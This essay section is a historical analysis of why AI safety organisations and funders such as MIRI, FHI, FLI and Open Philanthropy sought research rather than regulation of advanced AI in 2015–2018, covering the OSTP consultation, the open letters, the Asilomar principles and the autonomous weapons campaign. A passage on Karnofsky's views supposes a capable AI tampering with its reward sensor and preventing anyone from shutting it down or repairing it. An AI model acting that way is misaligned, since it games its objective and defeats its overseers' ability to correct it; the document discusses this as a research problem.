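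So Obama expected advanced AI to be a long way off and expected clear signs before it arrived. He could have been wrong about the signs even if the wait was long, and Yudkowsky argued a year later that there would be no clear warning. Obama's plan also left the hardest work to people who would inherit whatever institutions his generation had built.

The interview also bears on Musk's account of their 2015 meeting. Obama said that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" who were concerned about a superintelligent machine. His remark gives some support to Musk's claim that the two had discussed the subject, though "all of us" is loose and Obama mentioned neither a private meeting nor a request for regulation. His answer fits Musk's account of the result reasonably well, since he described the concern fairly but ranked it below others.

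### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, disagreed with the council's statement that many people had compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) compared AI instead to the first appearance of life on earth and the evolution of the human brain. He thought that AI would eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people. Those who could afford the most intelligent machines would use them to become richer still, he argued, and everyone else would be unable to follow the most important policy discussions.

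Hibbard argued that because officials underestimated AI, their recommendations on transparency were too weak. They wanted openness about how federally funded state and local systems made decisions, while he wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He granted that openness about how AI works could help people who wanted to build dangerous systems, but answered that even respectable companies may hide wrongdoing in secret software, as the Volkswagen emissions scandal had shown. He therefore also wanted the government to try to find and analyse powerful AI, as it already did with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He expected others to object that openness would weaken their competitive position, and replied that the government should defend the public's right to know how AI was changing their world.

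This directly challenges the claim that the right policies are the same either way. A public right to inspect every advanced system would be excessive for a technology on the scale of the mobile phone but modest for one on the scale of the human brain. A system for detecting powerful AI would also take years to build.

Hibbard is less convincing about motives. He suspected that OSTP's staff knowingly understated the impact to avoid alarming the public, but he offered no evidence, and the council had mentioned human extinction a few pages before the comparison with mobile phones. He also argued that better artificial brains were inevitable because human minds have a physical basis. Even if that is true, it doesn't show when they would arrive, so it would not have prompted an official to act who agreed with him but expected to have fifty years.

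### What the safety organisations asked for

The request for information let the safety organisations propose rules directly to the White House with little effort, but they asked mainly for research. MIRI collected excerpts from the responses that dealt with safety and long-term outcomes, including some from people who thought the whole concern was misguided. Because MIRI chose the excerpts and warned that they left out important nuance, they are better evidence of what these respondents emphasised than of the balance of views across all 161 responses.

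| Respondent | View of the long-term danger | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares, MIRI | Systems may pursue badly chosen goals all too well | Technical safety research, and no broad regulation |
| Nick Bostrom, FHI | A serious concern that research can already address | Work on four research topics, such as systems that don't resist interruption |
| Ian Goodfellow, OpenAI | Systems will need to share their users' values in the very long term | Public funding for early research |
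| Anthony Aguirre, FLI | Systems may fulfil the letter of a goal and miss its purpose | More money for research on safety, ethics and policy |
| Stephen Smith, Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | Most AI researchers are sceptical of superintelligence | Research on safety engineering, and possible limits on automated decisions |
| Tim Day, US Chamber of Commerce | Fears of rogue AI misunderstand the technology | Scrutiny of how people might misuse AI |
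| Ryan Hagemann, Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank | Entirely speculative | Less alarming language from officials |

The respondents disagreed about superintelligence far more than about what the government should do. Hagemann thought doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Day thought the fears assumed a machine with a will of its own. Soares argued instead that the danger comes from a machine that follows its programmed goals, not from one that wakes up and rebels. Yet Soares also recommended "against broad regulatory interventions". Hagemann even supported his position with a quote from FLI, which had said that the best way to win the race between technology and wisdom was to speed up safety research, not to slow technology down.

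AAAI, the main professional society for AI researchers, came closest to proposing a legal limit. Smith complained about Bostrom's book and did not want false perceptions of threat to curtail research. But he noted that automated systems, such as those that trade shares, can act faster and on a larger scale than people can supervise, and he suggested that the government consider whether to limit their speed and scale in some settings. He was sceptical of superintelligence but more willing to discuss restrictions than the institute most worried about it, perhaps because automated share trading already existed.

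The wording of the request explains some of this agreement. OSTP wanted comments "for the purpose of recommending directions for research" and identifying challenges and opportunities, according to the notice in Justia's *Office of Science and Technology Policy June 27, 2016* (2016), so respondents were likely to focus on research. But OSTP also listed the legal and governance implications of AI as a topic, as the first response in its *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows. MIRI could have used that topic to propose a regulator, but it recommended against broad regulation.

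This fits poorly with the opportunity explanation. If MIRI had avoided regulation only because nobody in government would listen, it would probably have asked for at least some when the White House invited its views. Soares's stated reasons were that experts were very uncertain about the future of AI, and that AI had great potential to save lives and solve social problems in the near future. Neither is a claim about when advanced AI would arrive, although uncertainty about the future includes uncertainty about dates. His one recommendation beyond research was that policymakers eventually give developers incentives to cooperate, so that they would not race each other.

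MIRI called the October report "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI reasonable, even though the council had just advised that concern about superintelligence should have little effect on policy. This reaction makes sense because MIRI wanted research and no broad regulation, and the White House had agreed to most of what it asked for.

### The Senate and the House of Commons

Legislators were interested in AI too, but they were no closer to regulating it. On 30 November 2016, three weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Republican Senator Ted Cruz chaired a subcommittee hearing called *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence*. The witnesses, including Moore, came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Cruz warned against letting China and Russia take the lead in AI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked for more support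 for basic research, better ways to measure progress, and closer contact between government and industry. He did not make the case for a regulator the main focus of his testimony, although Congress could have created one. Musk, who was a co-chair of OpenAI at the time of the hearing, asked the governors for a regulator eight months later.

In Britain, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016, the same day as the White House reports. The committee thought it was too soon for regulations covering the whole field, but wanted close scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions to begin at once. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, to advise the government on principles for developing and using AI.

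The White House argument left out institutions that are slow to build, such as a standing commission. The commission would have had no power to stop anyone, but a government that later wanted a regulator could have staffed it with people who had years of experience. The recommendation did not bind ministers, and they did not set up the commission. In November 2017 the British government announced a different advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

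### After January 2017

The White House published its October reports on AI less than four weeks before the election and a hundred days before the administration left office. The plan to monitor milestones relied on regular reports to senior officials, most of whom were about to leave their posts. Feldman, writing on 2 January 2017, expected most of the December recommendations to be abandoned, because Trump and the Republicans in Congress preferred smaller government and would favour business over labour.

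An early sign suggested that he was right. In March 2017 the new Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, told Axios that job losses from AI were "not even on our radar screen" and were 50 to 100 years away. Three months earlier, White House economists had called for aggressive action on the same problem. Officials who saw no urgency about job losses were unlikely to worry about superintelligence. OSTP had no Senate-confirmed director until January 2019. Senator Maria Cantwell and several colleagues introduced a bill in December 2017 to create an advisory committee on AI, but it did not pass.

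The administration returned to the subject in May 2018, when it set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Two months later, technical experts and legal scholars asked OSTP to consult the public as it had in 2016. The privacy group EPIC organised their letter, *Petition to OSTP for Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2018). That September NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, issued its *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018), which sought comments only on whether to revise the research plan. The updated plan of 2019 kept all seven strategies, including the one on safety, and added an eighth on partnerships with industry.

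The election therefore complicates any comparison with 2023. If there was an opening for AI policy in 2016, the safety organisations had from the announcement in May until the following January to use it, and they had few people in Washington. The lack of a policy turn in 2017 is weak evidence about their timelines, because the officials who had asked for their advice were gone. Their submissions of July 2016 are stronger evidence, because the White House was still asking for advice then.

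## Open letters and the Asilomar principles

Between 2015 and 2017, FLI hosted three joint declarations: an open letter on research, an open letter on autonomous weapons, and the Asilomar principles. Only the weapons letter called for a law. The drafters of a joint declaration usually have to drop whatever would put off too many signatories, so the text is better evidence of what hardly anyone in a large and mixed group minded than of what anyone most wanted. The safety organisations' submissions to the White House, which each organisation wrote alone, show what each of them wanted.

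### The Puerto Rico conference and its letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so that people could speak candidly. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had written the standard AI textbook with Norvig.

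The organisers scheduled superintelligence and law in separate sessions. On Sunday afternoon, Bostrom, Musk and others spoke about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI very rapidly becomes far more capable than people. Law took up the last morning, with self-driving cars as the main example. The organisers wrote that if such cars halved America's 32,000 yearly traffic deaths, carmakers would get 16,000 lawsuits instead of thank-you notes. The session also covered liability, crime, and military and financial systems. Speakers may have strayed from the programme, but the organisers had apparently planned to discuss law for machines that were nearly on the market rather than for the superintelligence Bostrom feared.

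CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced on 11 January that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter. A week later the total had passed 4,000, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*, and it eventually exceeded 11,000.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", so that systems do what people want. It did not call for government action or mention extinction, superintelligence or regulation, and its strongest warning was about "potential pitfalls". This mildness helps explain the range of signatories, which included both Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun. Two years later, LeCun dismissed fears of a robot takeover.

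The letter came with a longer document, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which treated policy as something to study. It called for research on how to judge policies, for instance by whether they could be enforced and compliance verified. It mentioned in passing the legal scholar Ryan Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission, without endorsing it.

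Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also had to justify long-term research to readers who disagreed about when, or whether, AI would surpass people. They compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying if the chance of a fire is more than negligible, even if a fire is unlikely. They argued that few researchers would confidently call the chance of human-level AI negligible, given how badly experts had done with such predictions before. Ernest Rutherford, for example, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933.

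The insurance argument works because the drafters asked for only a "modest investment" in research, which even someone who thought the danger was a century away might approve. A licensing law that slowed the whole industry would be a much larger sacrifice, and its supporters would have to show that the danger was fairly likely or fairly near. By asking only for research, the drafters avoided an argument about timelines that would probably have lost them many signatures.

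### What the signatures meant

GiveWell, whose Open Philanthropy project was then investigating the field, was unsure what the signatures on the open letter meant. Loss of control was one of many topics in the attached document, so the signatories might not have intended to call for research on it. GiveWell saw reason for concern either way. If the signatories did want such research, many eminent people took the problem seriously. If they did not, the fact that they had signed without any public disclaimer suggested that the people best placed to examine the danger were not doing so.

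This reasoning is a little too convenient. Expert support would be some evidence that the danger is real, but expert inattention would show only that few people had checked. That would make an investigation more valuable without making the danger more likely. GiveWell also left out the possibility that some people read the letter carefully and signed because they wanted more work on ordinary reliability. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, may have been one of them. He signed in 2015, and two years later he told FLI that he worried much more about job losses than about "Skynet", the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films.

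Open Philanthropy, a major funder, was itself wary of regulation. When it added money to FLI's research grants in 2015, its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) listed among the risks that any work in the field might attract attention and so lead to "counterproductive regulation". On balance, Open Philanthropy expected the research to make bad regulation less likely. Because it saw a premature law as one way its grant could do harm, it had little reason to regret that the letter did not ask for one.

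### How the Asilomar participants chose their principles

At Asilomar in January 2017, FLI tried to find out whether the AI community had a shared view of how AI should develop, a harder task than asking people to support research in general. The participants came from universities and companies, and CSER (2017) reported that they included its own founders and representatives of FHI.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers arrived at the text:

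- They read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, and listed the many views they found on how to manage it.
- They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into a set of candidate principles.
- They surveyed the attendees before the conference, collected corrections and new ideas, and revised the list heavily.
- At the conference, small groups discussed the candidates. They improved some, added others and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle.
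- The organisers then asked all the attendees how far they supported each version of each principle, and kept only those with the support of at least 90%.

The threshold let slightly more than a tenth of the room defeat any proposal, which favoured wording that people with different views could each accept for their own reasons. The organisers' account does not list the rejected proposals, so we can't tell whether anyone proposed a regulator and lost the vote. FLI's choice of whom to invite also mattered, because it determined whose agreement would count.

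Support of 90% for each principle also doesn't mean that 90% of the attendees supported the whole list. If exactly a tenth of them had opposed each of the 23 principles, the objections would have averaged 2.3 per person, and there might have been nobody who agreed with everything. Actual support may have been much higher, but signing the complete list is weak evidence that the signatory accepts any particular sentence in it.

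### What the principles require

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) include five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on "longer-term issues". The principles hardly mention governments, and none calls for a law or a regulator. The principle on links between science and policy calls for "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers, which the White House workshops of 2016 had arguably already provided.

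The text also names no one to check whether signatories keep to it, and it includes no reporting duty, complaints procedure or penalty. People signed as individuals, so the head of a laboratory could sign without binding the laboratory. When the principles appeared, Gizmodo pointed out that AI research, unlike many other technical fields, had no formal safety regulations or standards. The principles did not change that, as the five most relevant to advanced AI show.

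The race avoidance principle says that teams developing AI should cooperate actively "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". This commits a signatory to something a company could do, such as sharing safety methods with a rival. But it assumes that safety standards exist, and the field had no formal ones. It also relies on each team to cooperate when its competitors may not, the problem Musk raised with the governors six months later.

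Under the capability caution principle, signatories should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there is no consensus. The text deals with the dispute over timelines by giving no date. People who expect human-level AI in ten years and people who expect it in three hundred can both sign, provided they don't claim to know what AI will never do.

Weld agreed with the sentence but disliked it. He told FLI that it seemed to imply an immediate danger of superhuman AI, which he thought distracted people from nearer and probably bigger problems. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the opposite view. He argued that AI safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible, just as cryptographers routinely prepare for the worst case, because no harm is done if the assumption turns out to be wrong.

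Weld read a claim about dates into the sentence. But he was right that attention is limited, and this is also the weakness in Yampolskiy's comparison. Preparing for the worst is easy in cryptography, where it may mean little more than using a longer key. If preparing for the most capable AI meant stopping useful research, a mistaken forecast would lead people to give up that research needlessly.

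Under the *Importance* principle, people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources" because it could profoundly change life on earth. Under the *Risks* principle, they must also plan for its risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. The 2015 letter contained nothing so direct. By 2017, at least 90% of a room of AI researchers and executives would support a sentence about existential risk, which is good evidence that the subject had become acceptable among them.

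The sentence commits signatories to much less than it may appear to, because expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose two signatories agree that AI could kill everyone, but one puts the chance at 10% and the other at 1 in 10,000. Both can sign sincerely, even though the first should support a thousand times as much effort as the second. Timelines widen the range further, since a person who expects advanced AI in a century may think that almost no effort is warranted this decade.

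Under the principle on recursive self-improvement, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could make them rapidly better or more numerous "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". This comes closest to a rule, because it picks out a class of systems and imposes a duty. A legislator would still have to decide which measures count as strict and who judges them. The word "designed" may also exclude a system that learns to improve itself without its makers intending it. No laboratory had such a system in 2017, so the duty then required nothing of the signatories.

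*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from March 2026, is much firmer. Its supporters would forbid developers to design AI that can copy itself or improve itself autonomously, and they want independent overseers with the authority to prohibit a system, "not industry self-regulation". None of these demands requires knowledge that was unavailable in 2017, though it is unclear whether 90% of the people at Asilomar would have accepted them.

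### California's resolution and the later use of the principles

In 2018 the California legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in a concurrent resolution, which both houses vote on but the governor does not sign. Such a resolution does not have the force of law, so it gave state agencies no new powers and placed no new duties on companies, even though many of the world's leading AI companies were in the state.

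Another resolution, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), followed in June 2023. It would "express the support of the Legislature" for the principles as guiding values for AI and for related public policy. It had 52 Democratic and 18 Republican sponsors and did not need to go to a fiscal committee. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, gives 30 November 2024 as the date of enactment. That is probably a mistake, because the legislative session ended that day and the last action in the bill's record is a referral to the judiciary committee in August 2023.

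The California resolutions show that politicians from both parties were comfortable with a text that mentions existential risk and superintelligence. They are poor evidence that the same politicians would have voted for restrictions, because supporting a statement of values did not require them to choose between the people worried about AI and the companies that build it.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has made larger claims for the principles. Its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact*, made to the United Nations in March 2023, says that FLI created "one of the earliest sets of AI governance tools". Its *Asilomar AI Principles* calls them formative for many later efforts in AI ethics and governance. The principles were certainly early, and later drafters may well have read them. But FLI is describing its own work, and to show influence it would need to identify rules that would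 have been different without the principles.

The obvious criticism is that the principles are too vague for anyone to violate. FLI answered at the time that they were meant to start a discussion, and it published interviews in which signatories argued with the wording. Francesca Rossi of IBM, for example, thought that the principle on aligning AI with human values should not be limited to highly autonomous systems, since a machine that works closely with a person needs the same values. FLI's answer was fair for a text that was a few weeks old, but it became less convincing as the years passed. In its pause letter of March 2023, FLI quoted the principle on importance and complained that nobody was planning on the scale it called for.

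### The campaign against autonomous weapons

FLI did help to seek binding law on one subject, autonomous weapons. On 28 July 2015, at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires, researchers released a letter that called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". FLI hosted the text, checked the signatures and managed the list. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) reported that the signatories included Demis Hassabis, 21 of his colleagues at DeepMind, and more than 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations.

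The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, others would almost certainly follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so every significant power could produce them in large numbers. They would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords. The letter concluded that governments should prevent an arms race before it began. An article in The Conversation (2015), published with the letter, summarized the request as "ban offensive autonomous weapons".

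They joined an existing campaign. Diplomats from more than 90 countries had met in Geneva that April for their second round of talks on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2015). Russell told the delegates that AI researchers were beginning to see the prospect of these weapons as damaging to their field's reputation. Heather Roff, an expert for the campaign who had spoken on autonomous weapons in Puerto Rico, also addressed the meeting. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter was supposed to "help move the UN talks along", and governments were due to decide on 13 November whether to continue them.

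The weapons letter's demand for law does not seem to have put people off signing. By January 2016, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and over 17,000 other people had signed it. By FLI's count, it now has about 34,000 signatures, compared with about 11,000 for the research letter and fewer than 6,000 for the Asilomar principles. The totals partly reflect publicity, and anyone could sign. Still, they make it hard to argue that AI researchers in 2015 would have refused to support any legal restriction on AI.

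### Why weapons were different

Campaigners could explain to a diplomat what they wanted to ban. The letter covers weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention". This includes an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who match a description, but not a cruise missile or a drone with a human pilot. People could still argue over the meaning of "offensive" and "meaningful", but the definition gave someone drafting a ban a place to start. Superintelligence was harder to define in law because no example of it existed in 2015.

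The campaigners also had an existing forum for their request, whereas advanced AI had none. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, already had protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, so campaigners could ask for one more. They knew which officials would attend and when those officials would next make a decision.

The signatories also thought the harm was close. They described the weapons as feasible "within years, not decades", so they did not need to agree about human-level AI. Walsh told FLI in 2017 that militaries would begin with "stupid AI", which could not tell combatants from civilians, and that this was what worried him.

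Finally, most signatories would have given up very little under the ban. They wrote that most AI researchers had no interest in building weapons and feared a public backlash if others did. A ban would therefore have protected the rest of their work, which a law on advanced AI would have restricted.

The campaign also weakens the argument that there was little other policy work because research had to come first. In January 2015 Russell, Dewey and Tegmark listed as open questions whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough for a ban, and whether a ban could be enforced. Six months later FLI was hosting a demand for a ban, though the first grants for research on such questions had only just gone out. Having only volunteers at the time did not stop FLI from lending its name to a campaign for a law either.

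The autonomous weapons letter is less helpful in choosing between the timeline and opportunity explanations, because the danger was near and governments had also agreed to talk. But it does show that not every safety organisation kept away from lawmaking before 2023. FLI publicly pushed for a treaty, though about a different danger from the one in Bostrom's book.

The results so far also show that a forum guarantees little. In November 2026 the convention's members agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, without committing to make it binding. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had called for negotiations, as the Red Cross noted in Anews'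 *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In Kingdon's terms, the campaigners had a recognised problem and at least the outline of a proposal, but they lacked political support from the few countries whose agreement mattered most. A safety organisation seeking a treaty on advanced AI in 2015 would have had to persuade the same countries with a vaguer proposal about a more distant danger.

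## Why safety organisations chose research over regulation

FLI helped to campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the safety organisations did not campaign for a law on advanced AI. Some of them explained why in posts, talks and papers between 2016 and 2018. They were addressing donors, colleagues and people considering a career in the field, so they could discuss doubts and tactics that they would have left out of an open letter.

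Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, gave the fullest explanation in a May 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*. He announced that Open Philanthropy would commit more to AI that year than to any other cause. The commitment was mostly senior staff time, because he saw few projects ready for a grant.

### Open Philanthropy's fear of early regulation

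Karnofsky worried that transformative AI could cause a global catastrophe in two ways. Someone might misuse it to gain enormous power, or a very capable system might pursue a goal that its programmers had specified badly. He did not think either danger applied to the AI of 2016, so he wrote that government regulation "today would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive". Regulation might slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad.

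Karnofsky also called premature regulation "already a live risk", because AI risk had received so much attention, some of it exaggerated. This is hard to reconcile with what governments were doing, since Musk was still asking state governors for a regulator fourteen months later and Congress had created none by the end of 2017. Karnofsky may have meant only a small chance of a very bad law, but in hindsight he probably overestimated that chance.

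For the comparison with 2023, what Karnofsky believed matters more than whether he was right. According to the opportunity explanation, safety organisations stayed out of lobbying because officials would not listen. Karnofsky feared nearly the reverse, that officials would take the alarm seriously and act too soon. Someone with that fear has less reason to lobby as governments become more interested, at least until the right rules are clear.

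The fear also affected what he was willing to fund. He expected that people he paid to think about the misuse of AI would want to attract as much attention to it as possible, which could bring on the regulation he hoped to avoid. He was still interested in supporting institutions that would publicly analyse whether and when governments should intervene, even if they only argued against intervention in the foreseeable future. He suggested they might begin with nearer problems, such as the misuse of drones and surveillance.

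### How research could be urgent and regulation premature

In the same post, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He explained in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that he was fairly confident the most thorough possible investigation would put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident it would put it at 1% or more. He thought a philanthropist should treat a 20-year period as "urgent", because new fields of research can take decades to grow. Without this estimate, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but at a lower priority.

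An organisation could call the danger urgent and still oppose regulating it without contradiction. The home-insurance argument that accompanied FLI's 2015 letter applies here too, since research costs little enough to be worthwhile even if the danger is distant, and Karnofsky thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than 100 years away. A law that held back medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, however, would do harm from the day it took effect.

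Researchers could also start on a small version of the problem. Karnofsky cited DeepMind's Atari player, a program that learnt to play video games by trying to maximise a reward, the game's score. A far more capable system might find that it could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and then preventing anyone from shutting down or repairing the system. Researchers in 2016 could look for ways to design a simple program without this flaw. A regulator would have had to write rules either for future systems that nobody could describe or for existing ones that Karnofsky considered mostly harmless.

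Safety organisations also had little to lose by studying regulation for a few years before asking for it. If the 10% chance is spread evenly across the 20 years, an organisation that spends five years on study runs a 2.5% risk that transformative AI arrives before it starts to lobby. If the organisation comes to expect a 50% chance within ten years, again spread evenly, the same five years carry a 25% risk. These numbers are only illustrative, but an organisation could consistently prefer study in 2016 and lobbying later even if nothing except its timeline had changed.

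A regulator takes years to build, which weakens Karnofsky's position just as it weakens the White House's claim that the right policies were the same either way. The institutions he wanted to fund would have helped a government decide whether it needed a regulator, but policy analysts cannot inspect a laboratory. He might have answered that a badly designed regulator would be worse than none.

One of Open Philanthropy's main tests for any project was whether it would be useful if human-level AI arrived within about 20 years. Daniel Dewey, who ran its AI programme, gave a talk called *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) to effective altruists, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that included many people in the safety organisations. He said he still thought there was a more than 10% chance of human-level AI by 2036, and that the staff increasingly believed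 they could make the biggest difference if it came that soon.

The safety organisations' largest funder was already planning for a fairly short timeline when it chose research. This counts against the simplest version of the timeline explanation, in which the organisations felt no urgency until shortly before 2023.

### Nobody knew which law to ask for

At FHI, the main obstacle was not knowing which policies to pursue. Carrick Flynn, who managed its AI strategy programme, wrote in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) that "policy implementation" was "mostly stalled" and would remain so until researchers had a better idea of what to aim for. He used the term to cover lobbying, politics and everything else that people normally do to get a policy adopted.

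Flynn reported a "wide consensus" among effective altruists interested in AI that, apart from a few robust recommendations, nobody should propose concrete policies prematurely. Karnofsky and several FHI researchers had commented on drafts of the post, which makes the report more credible, although Flynn warned that they did not necessarily agree with him. He gave examples of questions that were still open:

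- Should intellectual property law for machine learning be tighter or looser?
- Should there be a national AI laboratory?
- Should developers be strictly liable for accidents, meaning liable even if they were not careless?
- How should governments regulate lethal autonomous weapons?

FLI had called for a ban on such weapons two years earlier, so Flynn's consensus evidently did not include everyone.

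He also worried that a wrong choice would be hard to reverse, since an organisation that has just won a law cannot easily ask for the opposite. In 1998, for example, when the consumer internet was new, the US Congress made it illegal to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works, in many cases even when the copying itself was lawful. The rule is still in force. But the difficulty of reversing laws is also a reason to act early, because if safety organisations stay away while others write the first AI laws, those laws will be just as hard to undo.

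In a reply to Flynn in *All of klevanoff's Comments + Replies*, a forum user agreed that a poor early move could make later correction harder, but objected that waiting for near-certainty was impractical. Flynn had asked for a clear overall strategic picture, not certainty. But he didn't explain how anyone would know when the picture was clear enough, and without such a test the waiting could go on indefinitely. The post is now labelled "no longer endorsed".

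Flynn called the missing work "disentanglement research". The EA Forum's entry *Disentanglement research* quotes his definition, which covers research on questions so new that the core concepts and methods are unclear. He thought very few people were good at it. He named Bostrom as one of them and admitted that he had tried it and failed.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), which Flynn wrote with Bostrom and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, starting in 2016, shows how far this research was from legislation. They assumed that superintelligence might arrive this century, and asked how that should change the policies of people with very different values. For example, they treated how much someone should want governments to emphasise economic equality in the special circumstances created by superintelligence as depending on how much emphasis that person favours now. If those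 circumstances call for a fixed increase, everyone should care more about equality than before, whether they started by caring a lot or a little. They called this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from each starting point instead of one correct policy for all.

Bostrom and colleagues derived criteria for judging AI policy proposals. For example, everyone alive during the transition to advanced AI should share in the benefits, because everyone would have been exposed to the risk, and nobody should mistreat digital minds that can suffer. They left concrete proposals to further research, so a legislator could not have drafted a bill from their paper. One criterion, however, was a reason not to wait. They thought events might move too fast for ordinary treaty-making, so the world would need to be able either to make and enforce decisions very quickly or to slow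 AI development down. Governments would have to build either capacity beforehand.

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, was similarly cautious. Its *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* advised new recruits to spend their first few years learning how government works, doing research and meeting people, "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". It warned that they could easily make things worse by accident, and cited the "unilateralist's curse". When many well-meaning groups can each act alone, the one that most overestimates the benefits may go ahead even if the others decide against it. If five organisations each have a 20% chance of wrongly judging a harmful bill to be good, and they judge independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one will lobby for it.

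### Keeping AI researchers on side

Karnofsky had another reason to avoid raising the alarm. Many AI researchers opposed regulation, and he feared they would become hostile to any discussion of the risks if they thought it would lead to new rules. Open Philanthropy's plan depended on these people, because Karnofsky wanted top researchers to take the lead on safety. He noted that the organisations most worried about AI employed few people with much experience of mainstream machine learning.

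There is mixed evidence about how realistic this fear was. In early 2016, Open Philanthropy asked to talk to 35 AI researchers it did not already know well, and spoke to 25. It found fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, and most of the researchers with an opinion seemed generally supportive of its goals. But a few prominent researchers it suspected of being very sceptical declined to talk. AAAI's complaint to the White House about Bostrom's book later that year suggests that safety organisations risked provoking some hostility.

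On the other hand, thousands of AI researchers had signed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons, so asking for a law did not always alienate them, at least when the law would not restrict their own work.

Open Philanthropy may also have been too close to the people whom a regulator would have regulated. Of his technical advisers, Karnofsky had discussed timelines most with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all close friends. By 2017 Open Philanthropy also had what Dewey called "a really active partnership" with OpenAI. Karnofsky did list the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. Friendship with researchers need not have made him oppose regulation, since Amodei had read drafts of Altman's proposal for a regulator. These documents don't show that such ties decided the matter, but the ties may have made it easier to believe that regulation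 was premature.

### Too few people, and too little influence

Dewey described two possible futures. In one, transformative AI arrives somewhat by surprise, and hardly anyone has spent a career thinking about its long-term effects. In the other, such people have worked together for years and criticised each other's ideas. He thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second future, so Open Philanthropy would try to bring that future about through field-building. This strategy was also practical because a philanthropist can measure whether a field is growing, but cannot run several experiments on the long-term future to see which one works.

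Dewey knew how to build a field of technical safety research. The field needed professors who could supervise students, students who wanted to work on the problem, and workshops where they could meet. Open Philanthropy had already made large grants to Stuart Russell and colleagues in Berkeley and to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal, and it planned a fellowship for PhD students. Dewey argued that this was among the best ways to prepare even if AI came soon, because PhD students already had many of the skills needed.

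He was far less sure about strategy and policy. "We're not really sure how to build this field," he said. The work required knowledge of geopolitics, machine learning and the history of technology, and no academic discipline combined them. Open Philanthropy was talking to government groups and think tanks, but its grants in this area were scattered and experimental. FHI couldn't hire everyone who was interested. According to Flynn, it had to fill four administrative and management posts within a few months, and lacking those staff made it harder to build research groups.

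A member of Dewey's audience asked whether anyone should try to slow AI down until these fields had matured. Dewey replied that his community did not have good ways to do this because so much money and pressure was behind the technology, and that it would take a concerted effort by a much larger community. He also doubted that slowing AI would help, since safety researchers need fairly capable systems to study.

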